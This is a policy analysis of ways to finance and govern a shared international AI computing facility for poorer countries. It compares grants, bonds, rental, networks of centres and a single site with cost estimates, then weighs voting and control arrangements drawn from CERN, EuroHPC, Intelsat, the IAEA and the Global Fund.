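Grants suit countries where compute is not the main shortage, because they can also pay for language data, engineers or a better internet connection. The recipient can also own what it buys, so a donor that leaves cannot switch off a cluster that a university has already installed, although the university may struggle to pay for the next one.

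A fund can count installed accelerators much more easily than it can tell whether nurses find the resulting service useful. If the fund paid on installation, a ministry could meet its target with machines that then sat idle.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. UNDP (2026) describes a plan to "orchestrate" $1 billion a year for ten years by studying each country's opportunities, preparing projects and bringing governments and investors together to finance them. Despite its name, the initiative is not a $10 billion fund. In October the partners were still working out how to deliver it. They plan to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027, but have reported no payments so far. They also say the initiative can contribute to 25 million jobs. An investment of $10 billion would be only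 $400 per job, so most of the jobs would have to come from something other than this money.

UNDP's partnership with the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, is just as new. Whitehead (2026) reports in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* that access to compute is a stated priority. Telecompaper's *UNDP and GSMA partner to foster African AI innovation* reports that the partners also want to turn early pilots into commercially viable services, with a focus on African language models. For now the partnership is an agreement to connect innovators with resources, not new computing capacity.

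UNDP has begun to install some hardware. Its *Africa's AI Moment* (2025) describes small "compute nodes" for start-ups and universities, which it forecasts will cut operating costs by up to $600,000 a year. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that would pay for about 23 accelerators running all year. The scale is realistic for a country's first installation.

### Ways to raise the money

Besides ordinary donations, the United Nations report describes several less common ways to pay for the fund.

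Under a voluntary levy, a group of large technology platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion of transactions at 0.05 per cent, or $10 trillion at 0.01 per cent. Guterres cites the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, an average of roughly $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health organisation. Governments impose that charge by law, whereas a company could leave a voluntary levy after a bad quarter or a dispute about who gets the computing time.

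The proposed bonds would copy a scheme for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. In that scheme, donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges, Gavi receives the money at once, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. If donors pledged $300 million a year for ten years, an AI fund could raise about $2.4 billion immediately at 4 per cent interest. The remaining $600 million of the donors' payments would go to investors as interest.

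Guterres considers bonds particularly suitable for data centres, which need a lot of money at the start and bring long-term benefits. The building and its power supply do bring long-term benefits, but accelerators go out of date in a few years, so donors could still be paying in the tenth year for machines that the operator scrapped in the fifth. Spreading the cost over a long period makes more sense for vaccines, which can protect a child for decades.

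Debt forgiveness would take the form of a swap, in which a creditor cancels part of a country's debt and the country invests an equal amount in AI infrastructure and skills. If a government owes $40 million over four years and would otherwise have paid it, the swap frees $10 million a year to spend at home. If the government has already stopped paying, the swap frees no cash and creates a new spending obligation. The countries with suitable debts and willing creditors may also not be the ones with the least compute.

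Finally, development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants. If they lent three dollars for every dollar of grants, $1 billion in grants would become $4 billion of investment, but the recipients would have to repay $3 billion with interest. Loans could work well for a power line that earns money for thirty years, but they would be risky for accelerators, especially in a tier 0 country whose early projects may earn nothing.

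A permanent data centre needs reliable income more than a large first donation. Of these methods, only the binding pledges behind the bonds would provide it, and only if the fund spent the proceeds gradually.

### Cloud credits and bulk rental

Cloud credits are vouchers for computing time on one company's machines. They cost the recipient nothing and can be used within days. The United Nations report suggests a matching service where companies would offer credits or cheap services "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A start-up that builds its product around one cloud may find it expensive to switch to another when the credits run out.

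With bulk rental, a single buyer signs a large contract and divides the accelerator-hours among users. Fabro Steibel, who runs a Brazilian technology institute, calls his version "Gavi for AI". According to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), he imagines one group managing the money, another deciding what to buy, and a third deciding how to share the capacity. On the same panel, Canadian official Alisson O'Beirne said countries negotiate better together than alone. She also announced $10 million from a Canadian development agency, working with the UK, for an "equal compute network". At $3 per accelerator-hour, that would rent about 380 accelerators for a year.

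The comparison with Gavi is limited because a UN buyer of AI chips would have less influence over its suppliers. Steibel says that Gavi is responsible for more than a third of the vaccines purchased worldwide each year, so manufacturers have to take its demands into account. By contrast, $3 billion would buy about 86,000 accelerators at $35,000 each, roughly 2 per cent of what the largest chip suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone. A UN buyer could probably get a volume discount, but it could not change what the industry makes or which customers it supplies first.

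India's subsidised GPU scheme is the best existing test of bulk rental. Private companies own and operate the machines, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the price for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The government has advertised a subsidised price of about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, which is well under a dollar, so even with the full subsidy the companies receive only a little over a dollar. The pool of around 38,000 GPUs includes slower chips, which partly explains the low price, but competition among the suppliers probably helped too.

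The scheme has also produced models. The government allocated 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, more than a tenth of the pool, to Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Sarvam presented models it had trained from scratch. A body with dozens of members would find it much harder than a single government to agree on which company to favour in this way.

African companies have started to rent out accelerators as well. Cassava Technologies has more than 2,000 GPUs at its "AI factory", or AI data centre, in Cape Town, according to *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026). An executive at Liquid C2, a company that works with Cassava, said that Cassava's AI factories had filled up sooner than expected. He has a commercial reason to overstate demand, but some African customers do seem willing to pay for local machines. This is consistent with the very low cloud spending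 of low-income countries, since South Africa is much richer than they are.

In September, Cassava and Vodafone Egypt launched Egypt's first AI factory, which rents GPUs to businesses and government bodies (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). Cassava plans to build much more than it has so far. Its founder spoke in 2025 of 12,000 GPUs at five African sites, and the company now hopes for 40,000 by 2030. Ziaad Suleman, who runs its South African business, told Bannier that the final number would depend on customers and on how the technology changes.

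A shared fund could rent from such companies and keep some of the money and skills in the region, but it would have less choice of hardware. Google offers none of its own AI chips in African locations (Newzroom dot Africa, *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa*, 2026), so customers who want them must send their data abroad. This adds delays, transfer fees and legal work.

UNDP is also looking for an alternative to the big American cloud providers. Its five-country pilot is a partnership with the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss-based organisation that develops decentralised cloud technology. UNDP had not yet chosen the countries when *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) described the pilot in August. Each government will propose a problem to work on. One possible project would analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while the government keeps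 control of the data.

UNDP will judge the pilots by what they cost, how easy they are to use and whether officials think they are worth expanding. The chair of Pakistan's digital authority says the country already has several applications running on DFINITY's tools, but the UNDP pilots have no published results yet. A government that moves from Amazon to DFINITY swaps one supplier for another, so it would be worth testing how easily a country can leave DFINITY.

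Rented capacity is the quickest option to start and the easiest to stop. The UN buyer can switch suppliers when the contract ends and never has to sell old chips. But the company or its government could still cut users off, regardless of what the buyer had agreed.

### A network of centres that share time

In a network of national centres, each centre keeps its own machines and offers some of their computing time to the others. If twenty centres had 500 accelerators each and offered a tenth of the machines' time, they could share the equivalent of 1,000 accelerators without building anything. Users in Asia could run jobs on African machines during the African night. If one centre lost power or fell under sanctions, the others could keep running.

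Linked national centres could not easily combine their machines for one large training run, because the links between cities are far slower than those inside a data centre. They would also need common accounts, security checks and software, which someone would have to maintain. The greatest weakness is that any centre can withdraw its offer, and a university whose own researchers are waiting for accelerators has a strong reason to serve them first.

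The UN-supported network has not yet announced any shared computing hours. The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), one of two older schemes, brings together Swiss public bodies, European research organisations and Data Science Africa. According to LUMI, a supercomputer centre in Finland, ICAIN's founders could offer time on two of the most powerful machines, LUMI itself and Alps in Switzerland. They planned the first projects for 2024 and hoped to finish setting up the organisation by 2025. There is still little public evidence of what researchers in Africa have gained from it.

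The other scheme is the International Consortium for Scientific Computing (ICOMP), which the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste launched in 2024 at a symposium for its 60th anniversary. The programme, as ICTP describes it, begins with degrees and careers in computational science and with research collaborations, so it is at least as concerned with training and collaboration as with access to computers. ICTP's *Access to Computational Resources* also describes an agreement with CECAM, a European centre for computational science, to help researchers in Africa use supercomputers. ICOMP too has published few results that would let an outsider work out how many hours of computing time it has provided.

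Crane AI Labs, a language technology company, processed Luganda, a Ugandan language, on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer in the EU's EuroHPC network. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* describes this as the first time an African company in the field had used one of Europe's supercomputers to run a model. The result is real but small, and if Crane was the first, other African companies in its field had not benefited from these machines before.

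Academic researchers have a wider choice. Those outside Europe can apply for some of the millions of GPU-hours the Swiss AI Initiative offers on the Alps supercomputer, according to Swissnex's *Compute Grants & Collaboration Projects with the Swiss AI Initiative*. The offer covers universities and public research organisations, so a health ministry that wanted to run an assistant day and night would need a different supplier.

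Domestic demand is another obstacle. According to LUMI, researchers in one Finnish call for very large projects requested three times the available GPU time. A centre in that position can still reserve hours for foreign users, but only by turning away more of its own scientists. Designers of a network should therefore ask for a signed agreement that sets a fixed number of hours, with some compensation if a centre fails to deliver them.

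### One facility under an international body

An international body could instead own a single large site, as the physics laboratory CERN owns its particle accelerators. The body's members would decide who used the machines, and a user with an approved project would not have to compete with the host country's scientists. A large site can also keep its chips busier than many small sites can, and can connect them for training runs too large for any small centre.

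ICTP is a more modest precedent than CERN. Italy, UNESCO and the International Atomic Energy Agency govern it under a joint agreement, and it receives more than 5,000 scientists from over 150 countries in a typical year, according to *Applied Scientific Computing at ICTP in the Era of the AI* (Girotto, 2026). This suggests that an international body can serve researchers from poor countries without requiring each of their governments to pay, although a data centre costs far more to run than seminars.

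A facility with 10,000 accelerators is a useful example to cost because it would be large for a UN project but small for a technology company. Boyd Chislett of Cassava says that 40,000 GPUs need over 100 megawatts (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). At that rate, 10,000 would need about 25 megawatts. This is more than the 14 megawatts that 10,000 H100-class chips might draw, but newer chips use more power and a site needs spare capacity.

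| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 at $35,000 each | $350 million |
| Servers, internal network and storage | $15,000 per accelerator | $150 million |
| Building, power and cooling | 25 megawatts at $10 million each | $250 million |
| Total to build | | $750 million |
| Electricity | 23 megawatts on average, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $20 million a year |
| Staff | 150 people at $100,000 each | $15 million a year |
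| Repairs, software and internet connection | 5 per cent of the hardware's price | $25 million a year |
| Saving for new hardware | $500 million every four years | $125 million a year |

After it opens, the facility would therefore need about $185 million a year, of which only $60 million pays for daily operation. If the founders budgeted for operation alone, the equipment would still run well but be outdated by the fifth or sixth year. Adding the cost of the building, spread over twelve years, brings the full yearly cost to about $205 million. If users keep the accelerators busy 80 per cent of the time, they get 70 million accelerator-hours a year at just under $3 each.

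The estimate could easily be a third too high or too low. Doubling electricity prices would raise the yearly cost by only a tenth. Delays matter more, because accelerators that spend a year in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection lose about a quarter of their useful life.

Delays to large data centres are fairly common. In 2024, the technology companies Microsoft and G42 announced a data centre in Kenya worth more than $1 billion, to run on geothermal power at Olkaria. By June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), it had become an example of how power supply, policy and public concerns can delay a large project. Neighbours may also object even when the grid can supply enough power. Awonusi (2026), in *The grid inside the grid*, warns that the electricity deals of Africa's AI factories could create separate private power systems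 inside public ones.

One export decision, fire or quarrel with the host country could also stop all of a single facility's work. Members may agree to build it and then disagree for years about who should use it. Unlike an empty network, which costs little, a data centre left half-empty by such a dispute would cost almost as much as a full one.

### A joint project to build frontier models

The most ambitious form would pool enough money, engineers and accelerators to train models that compete with the best American and Chinese ones. Contributors would choose the training data, the languages and the kinds of request the models refuse, which would give them more influence over the technology itself than any other form. The UN's scientific panel wrote in July that advanced AI is increasingly beyond the reach of individual states and may require coalitions.

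No group of UN members has started such a project, and the closest efforts are much smaller. In July 2026 Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined the GSMA in ATLAS Umoja AI, a programme to build language models using Nigeria's earlier work as a template (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). The programme has only been announced so far, and serving African languages, its goal, needs only a tiny fraction of the compute that a frontier project would.

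The members would also have to decide what to do with a finished model. If they publish the weights, countries that paid nothing get the model too, and each member has a reason to let the others pay for the next one. If they keep the weights secret, they have to agree on who may use the model, and the state that hosts the machines is best placed to take it. A very capable model would also be more dangerous if criminals or hostile governments obtained it.

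Publishing the weights would not be enough to reach the poorest countries either, because a country that cannot run today's open-weight models would gain nothing from a slightly better one. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the UN University, writes in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that a system can have an open licence and still be out of reach of people who lack data, machines and expertise.

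Speed is probably the hardest problem. An international project might need two years to agree on a budget and a site, and by then its original target would be out of date. It would also compete for engineers with companies that can offer far higher salaries. I expect a joint project would work only with a few committed members that had already shared a facility for some years.

### What $3 billion would buy

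The estimates below compare the five forms at the same budget, Guterres's $3 billion target. They use the facility's costs of about $99,000 per accelerator for four years, including each accelerator's share of the building, and leave out inflation, interest and taxes.

| Form | What $3 billion buys | Accelerator-hours in use |
|---|---|---|
| Grant fund | 165 accelerators in each of 92 countries for four years, plus $16 million each for skills and data | 210 million |
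| Bulk rental | Computing time at $4 an hour | 750 million |
| Linked centres | Ten regional centres with 2,750 accelerators each for four years | 670 million |
| One facility | 10,000 accelerators for twelve years, with about $500 million left over | 840 million |
| Joint frontier project | Two models, including experiments, data and salaries | 690 million |

The grant fund's total is low partly because half of its money goes on things other than machines. Much of the remaining shortfall comes from idle time. The estimate assumes that small national installations are busy 40 per cent of the time, since people use public services mostly during the day, compared with 70 per cent for regional centres and 80 per cent for the single facility. Each hour in use therefore costs about $7 with grants and $3 at the single facility.

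If the 92 national installations shared their idle machines and reached 70 per cent utilisation, they would supply 370 million hours of computing instead of 210 million. Sharing would cost little more than software and a small staff. The extra capacity is the best reason to combine grants with a network, and donors could make sharing a condition of each grant.

For the frontier project, the table assumes that experiments and failed runs take four times as much compute as the final run, and that salaries and data cost $450 million per model. Two models would be a poor return on $3 billion if both fell behind within a year. The same number of computing hours could run the national assistant for a country of 20 million people for more than 1,000 years.

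Whether renting is cheaper than owning depends on demand. The facility costs about $205 million a year even if nobody uses it. At $4 per chip-hour, the same money rents 51 million chip-hours, or 59 per cent of what the facility could supply running constantly. Below that level of use, renting is cheaper. If a UN tender got close to the Indian price of just over a dollar, renting would be cheaper even at full use, though the chips might be slower.

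Founders could therefore rent for the first two or three years and record how much computing time users need. They would have good grounds to build once demand stayed above about 50 million accelerator-hours a year. Building first would commit the members before anyone knows whether the facility would have users. Renting would also give the UN some experience as a customer, which should help it negotiate with contractors later.

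If the 10,000-accelerator facility were open to all on equal terms, one rich country's scientists could fill it. Researchers asked France's national computing centres for 171 million GPU-hours in 2025, according to GENCI, the French agency for scientific supercomputing. That is more than twice what the facility would supply in a year.

These sums are small by the industry's standards. At the start of 2026, Amazon expected capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet, which owns Google, $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Much of this was for AI. At their combined rate of about $500 billion a year, $3 billion would cover around two days of spending, and the cost of building the whole facility would cover about thirteen hours. The facility's 10,000 accelerators would still be more than ten times the number that GeekWire reported for African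 researchers training local-language models.

### The charge of duplication

Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, expects that countries which each build their own version of the same technology will produce "synchronized mediocrity" and end up a generation behind. He would rather they use trusted partners' technology and build something new on top of it. He thinks each country should own a "learning loop", the knowledge that its companies and institutions gain as they solve problems.

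The costs above partly support him. Ninety-two separate installations would waste a lot of money on idle machines, and a national frontier model would be worse. But countries can reduce this waste by sharing machines, without relying on American companies for everything. His objection is weak against a regional centre or a UN-run facility, because both are meant to avoid duplication.

Being a generation behind also matters little for most everyday public services. To start a learning loop, a country needs its first engineers, datasets and test projects, which is roughly what a grant for minimum AI capacity would pay for.

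After the cut-off of June 2026, a modest duplicate also looks like reasonable insurance, even if it is wasteful in a normal year.

### The charge of dependence

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, criticises the UN's plans in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026). McNeil argues that if technology companies supplied a global fund's money, computing time, models and training, countries would gain access to AI but become more dependent on the companies that control the infrastructure. A nationally owned data centre might not help much, because it could still run on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

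McNeil attributes the fund to the UN's scientific panel, but Guterres proposed it. McNeil's worry is otherwise well founded, since the United Nations report openly offers companies new markets in return for help. Companies are already closely involved in smaller projects. In September, Google helped launch a free AI course for African public officials with the African Development Bank, a UNDP centre and the training company Apolitical, according to allAfrica's *UNGA81* (2026). The course may well be good, but some of those officials will later decide whose AI their ministries buy.

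In the plan's defence, Guterres wants governments and philanthropies to provide the core funding, and he wants the advisory group to avoid "undue preponderance of commercial interests". Refusing all help from foreign companies would not make a country without any AI capacity freer, because it would still depend on them and have nobody who could judge their offers.

A company's control over the projects it helps depends heavily on what it gives. A company that gives cash to a fund has no direct hold over a clinic the fund supports. If it gives cloud credits instead, it owns the machines the clinic uses, can end the service and learns which projects are promising. McNeil's objection is therefore strongest against cloud credits and weakest against a facility that members pay for themselves, though that facility would still have to buy its chips from an outside supplier.

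ICTworks, a website on technology and development, suggests a compromise for Africa that also answers some of Helberg's points. Countries would own a basic "floor" of open models, local-language data and shared regional compute, and borrow frontier technology on terms that let them withdraw. They would pool their demand, because a bloc has some bargaining power with Nvidia or the US government and a single country has almost none.

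A fund could adopt rules that limit its dependence on any one donor. It could accept cash from companies but cap each company's share at, for example, a tenth of the budget, so that it could keep operating if one withdrew. It could accept computing credits only for experiments, and require every public service it paid for to run on at least two suppliers' machines. Testing the switch between suppliers once a year would take some staff time and a few thousand accelerator-hours, and would quickly show which services could not run without their donor.

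## Dividing votes and authority over the facility

Rules that cap a donor's share or require a second supplier protect a shared facility only if someone has the authority to enforce them. The founders have to assign that authority in a charter, usually a treaty or a set of statutes. The facility with 10,000 accelerators is again a useful example of the powers involved.

- Budget. Somebody sets the yearly total, including the savings for new hardware.
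- Director. The director hires the staff, signs contracts with the operator and suppliers, and drafts most of the papers that members vote on.
- Access rules. These cover who may apply for computing time, what they may do with it and who judges the applications.
- Expansion. New machines, a second site or extra members would change what everyone pays and gets.
- Suspension. A member that stops paying or breaks the rules could lose its vote, its computing time or both.
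- Closure. Somebody must be able to shut the facility and say who gets the machines and any money left.

No single majority suits all six decisions. A high threshold protects a small member from expulsion, but the same threshold for buying accelerators would let one objector delay the order until the old machines were obsolete. Most existing bodies therefore use different voting rules for different decisions.

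### One vote for each state

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote. Budgets, suspensions and expulsions need the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and most other questions need a simple majority. If all members vote, 129 states can pass a budget against the other 64. The United States and China have only two votes between them but together owe about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget.

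This rule would formally give poorer countries firm control over a facility that the Assembly set up, but the countries able to fund it would have little reason to join. Even in the Assembly, formal equality has limits, because members can only appoint a Secretary-General whom the Security Council has recommended.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, uses the same principle in a smaller and richer group. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in the Council, whatever it pays. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and the yearly budget needs two-thirds of those voting. Starting a new programme, appointing or dismissing a director-general, or expelling a member needs two-thirds of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Admitting a new member needs the consent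 of every existing member.

Each member's contribution is based on its national income, averaged over three years. The Council revises the scale every three years and can reduce a poorer member's contribution. Germany pays roughly a fifth of the total and has only one vote, but the convention protects large payers in other ways. The Council can cap the percentage of a programme's cost that any one member has to pay, and any state in that programme can then block a change to the cap.

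Members also choose which programmes to join, but must join at least one basic programme. They pay only for those they join, and on most questions about a programme only its participants vote. Where a decision about a programme needs two-thirds of all members, it also needs two-thirds of the participants. In a council of 24 with nine participants, 16 states would have to agree, including at least six of the nine.

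A computing facility could copy this fairly easily. Every member might pay for a basic programme of language models and public services, while a smaller group paid for drug research on extra machines. That would let ambitious members expand the facility without charging the others, but a country too poor to join the extra programmes would have no vote on them.

Equal votes work at CERN partly because its members are mostly rich neighbouring countries that all pay and all have physicists who want to use the machines. A UN facility would have many members that pay little or nothing, which makes CERN's success weaker evidence that equal votes would work there.

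### Votes in proportion to money

EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, is the closest model because it owns computing hardware together with states. Under a 2021 EU regulation, the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds half of the votes on the governing board and must cast them as a block. The participating states share the other half, in proportions that depend on what is being voted on.

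- For the administrative budget, the director and the rules of access to the EU's computing time, each state has an equal vote. A decision needs the Commission and at least half of the states' votes.
- For planning purchases and choosing host sites, only EU member states vote alongside the Commission. A decision needs the Commission and 55 per cent of those states, which must contain 65 per cent of their combined population.
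- For buying, selling or scrapping a particular supercomputer, the states' votes are in proportion to what each has committed to that machine. A decision needs 75 per cent of all votes, including those of absent members.

The last rule can give a host state a veto as well as the Commission. Suppose a host state commits 60 per cent of the states' money for a machine and four partners commit 10 per cent each. Out of 100 votes, the Commission has 50, the host 30 and each partner 5. The Commission and all four partners have only 70 votes between them, so the host can block a sale. The Commission and the host have 80, enough to sell the machine even if every partner objects.

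EuroHPC owns its largest machines outright. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running each one, the host state or a group of states pays the rest, and a local computing centre operates it. EuroHPC and the host co-own mid-range machines, for which the EU pays up to 35 per cent of the cost. After at least five years, the board can sell or scrap one of the largest machines, or transfer it to the hosting centre, which pays its remaining value.

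Shares of computing time also depend on funding. If the example machine supplied 70 million accelerator-hours a year and the EU had paid half, EuroHPC would allocate only 35 million of them, even though it owns the whole machine. The host and its partners would divide the other 35 million among themselves. If they did so by contribution, the host would get 21 million and each partner 3.5 million.

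This would be a serious problem for a facility meant to serve poorer countries, because a state that pays nothing would get no hours of its own. Researchers from countries outside the EU's programmes depend on EuroHPC's board, which can give them time in "duly justified cases", taking the EU's interests into account. A UN facility could adopt EuroHPC's voting rules but would need a different way to divide its hours, such as a reserved share for members that cannot pay.

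In January 2026 the EU adapted the model for AI gigafactories, sites big enough to train very large AI models. Consortia, which can include private companies, will build and run them. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU pays for up to 17 per cent of the computing infrastructure and one or more states pay at least as much. If both pay 17 per cent, governments get about a third of the computing time.

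The Commission and the states that helped to pay for a site also sit on its public governance body, which has a veto over a short list of decisions. The consortium needs the body's approval before giving access to foreign organisations that raise security concerns, changing the site's ultimate ownership, moving critical assets out of the EU or significantly changing the site's strategic purpose. The arrangement is too new to have a track record, but it is attractive for the UN because a veto over four or five dangerous decisions should cost much less than a majority stake.

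### Votes in proportion to use

Intelsat, which ran a shared system of communications satellites, tied members' votes to their use of the system. It began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave Comsat, the American member, about 61 per cent of the votes, and Comsat also managed the system. Other members objected to Comsat's double role and to the number of contracts that went to American manufacturers.

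Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, each member's investment share was based on its share of the traffic, and its votes on the board were based on its investment. No board member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three board members, whatever their shares. By the 1980s the American share had fallen to roughly a quarter as other countries used the satellites more.

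Use-based voting is appealing for a computing facility because the countries that depend on it most would have the most say. But Intelsat's users also had to invest in proportion to their use. If heavy users paid nothing, they could vote for more computing time at the donors' expense. Countries with few engineers would also start with few votes and might never get the access rules that would help them catch up.

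### Boards with reserved seats

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves some seats on its 35-member Board of Governors for technically capable countries. Each year the outgoing board designates the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both overall and within their regions, which in practice fills 13 seats. The General Conference, made up of all member states, elects the other 22 with attention to regional balance. Each governor has one vote. Decisions on the size of the budget need two-thirds of those voting, and most other decisions need a simple majority.

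A similar board for computing power would give the United States and China seats for as long as they kept their lead. That might persuade them to join, and they could not pass anything without other members' votes. The risk is that they might keep the seats after losing that lead, because a board's makeup can be hard to change. IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the agency's board to 43 seats, but by 2025 too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

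The Global Fund (2016), which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, reserves seats for donors, recipients and outsiders. Its board has 20 voting members, who form two groups of ten:

- eight donors, a company representative and a private foundation;
- seven developing countries, two non-governmental organisations and a representative of people living with the diseases.

When consensus fails, a motion needs two-thirds of those present in each group. If all 20 members attend, it needs seven votes in each group, so any four members of either group can block it. The chair and vice-chair come from different groups and swap every three years.

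This rule makes it hard for one side to gain power by adding seats. An amendment in the Global Fund's *Board Decisions* raised the number of donor seats from seven to eight. Under ordinary voting, the extra seat would have weakened the recipients a little, but the donors still needed support from two-thirds of the recipients' group.

The detailed voting rules do give donors one advantage. The board can approve a motion without a meeting unless enough members object. Four objections from either the donor group or the recipient group block a grant, but blocking a refusal takes four from each, so recipients cannot do it without some support from the donor group.

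Guterres modelled the facility on the Global Fund, but the United Nations report leaves out the rule that makes the fund work. He asks for "balanced representation" among donors, recipients and others, but does not specify the number of seats, the majority needed for a decision or how the chair would be chosen. Smaller donors and civil society would give their views through an advisory group.

Control of the committee depends heavily on the missing numbers. With five donors, three UN agencies and two recipients, a simple majority would let the donors and one agency decide everything. The agencies might also hope to run projects with the fund's money, which would make them reluctant to annoy the donors. If each decision needed the recipients' approval as a separate group, their two seats would give them a veto.

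The table applies the rules of three of these bodies to the six decisions, or to the nearest equivalent.

| Decision | CERN | EuroHPC | The Global Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Two-thirds of members voting | For administration, the Commission and half of the states' votes | Two-thirds of each group |
| Director | Two-thirds of all members | The Commission and half of the states' votes | Two-thirds of each group |
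| Access, or grants | Usually a majority of members voting | As for the director, but only for the EU's share of time | Two-thirds of each group, after expert review |
| Expansion | Two-thirds of all members for a programme, unanimity for a new member | For machines, the Commission and 55 per cent of EU states with 65 per cent of their population | Two-thirds of each group for new seats |
| Removal of a member | Two-thirds of all members | The Commission and half of the states' votes | Each constituency chooses its own representative |
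| Closure | Agreement among members, or fewer than five members left | For one machine, 75 per cent of votes weighted by money | The board, with the Swiss regulator's consent |

### How much power a vote gives

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In the European Economic Community of 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision by qualified majority usually needed 12 of the 17. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had an even number of votes.

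The Banzhaf index measures this. It counts the winning coalitions in which each member is decisive, meaning that the coalition would lose without that member. Suppose four members pay for a facility and receive votes in proportion to their contributions: A has 45, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 10. The table shows every winning coalition if a decision needs 51 votes, and what changes if it needs 75.

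| Coalition | Votes | Decisive if 51 are needed | Decisive if 75 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B | Coalition loses |
| A, C | 65 | A, C | Coalition loses |
| A, D | 55 | A, D | Coalition loses |
| A, B, C | 90 | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 75 | A | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | 55 | B, C, D | Coalition loses |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | Nobody | A |
| Times decisive | | A 6, B 2, C 2, D 2 | A 4, B 2, C 2, D 2 |

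When 51 votes are needed, D, which pays 10 per cent, has as much power as B, which pays 25. Either can win with A or with the other two members, so B's extra votes make no difference, and B could reasonably question why it should pay more. A has half of all the decisive votes, slightly more than its share of the money.

With 75 needed, A belongs to every winning coalition and therefore has a veto. Yet its share of the decisive votes falls from 50 to 40 per cent, because it now needs two partners instead of one to pass a decision. The veto may be more dangerous than the power to pass decisions, because the facility has to buy new hardware every few years and A could block the purchases.

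Founders often compromise by requiring a majority of members as well as of votes. In this example, that can leave the weighted votes with no effect. If a decision needs 51 votes and three of the four members, any three members can pass it, since even B, C and D have 55 votes between them. Each member is then decisive three times, so A would pay 45 per cent for the same power as D.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is rarely true of states. If A could count on the vote of D, the member that paid the least, perhaps because D relied on A's aid, the two would have 55 votes and A would control every decision that needed 51. If decisions needed 75, they would still have to persuade B or C. Anyone drafting a charter should therefore test its voting rules against likely alliances as well as the formal list of members.

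### Control that bypasses the vote

Members can also get their way by attaching conditions to funding, lending staff or threatening to leave, all of which have happened many times in international bodies.

Earmarked money lets a donor choose the work without asking the other members. The World Health Organization gives each member state one vote, but in 2020–21 the fees that all members owe covered only 16 per cent of its approved budget. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, largely for purposes the donors had chosen, such as polio eradication. In 2022 the members agreed to raise the compulsory fees to half of the core budget by 2030–31. In a computing facility, a donor could pay for 2,000 accelerators and reserve them for its preferred field, and the members could then set priorities only for the remaining capacity.

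EuroHPC's rules include some earmarking. Each state can veto the use of its own money for applicants on its territory, even if the expert reviewers ranked them highly. This probably makes finance ministries more willing to contribute, though it weakens the joint selection.

When a body depends on repeated contributions, a large donor can limit its funds at each round without winning a vote. Donors replenish the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, every three years. In 1984 the United States limited its contribution to $750 million a year. It paid a quarter of the total and other donors matched their payments to its share, so the replenishment came to $9 billion, although many of them had been ready to support $12 billion.

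When the facility buys its next set of accelerators, a member due to pay 30 per cent of the $500 million cost could withhold its $150 million until the others changed the access rules. Saving the money in yearly instalments, in an account that no single member can freeze, would remove much of this pressure.

Lending staff looks generous but can be the most intrusive method. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission searched Iraq for banned weapons. Governments lent the inspectors and mostly paid them. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq's communications. The body that replaced the commission hired its inspectors as UN employees. At a data centre, a systems administrator lent by a government could copy a ministry's files, which would be far harder to detect than an inspector planting a listening device.

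Poorer countries also object to borrowed staff because they cannot afford to lend any. In 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase out the officers whom governments, mostly rich ones, had lent free of charge to the UN's peacekeeping headquarters.

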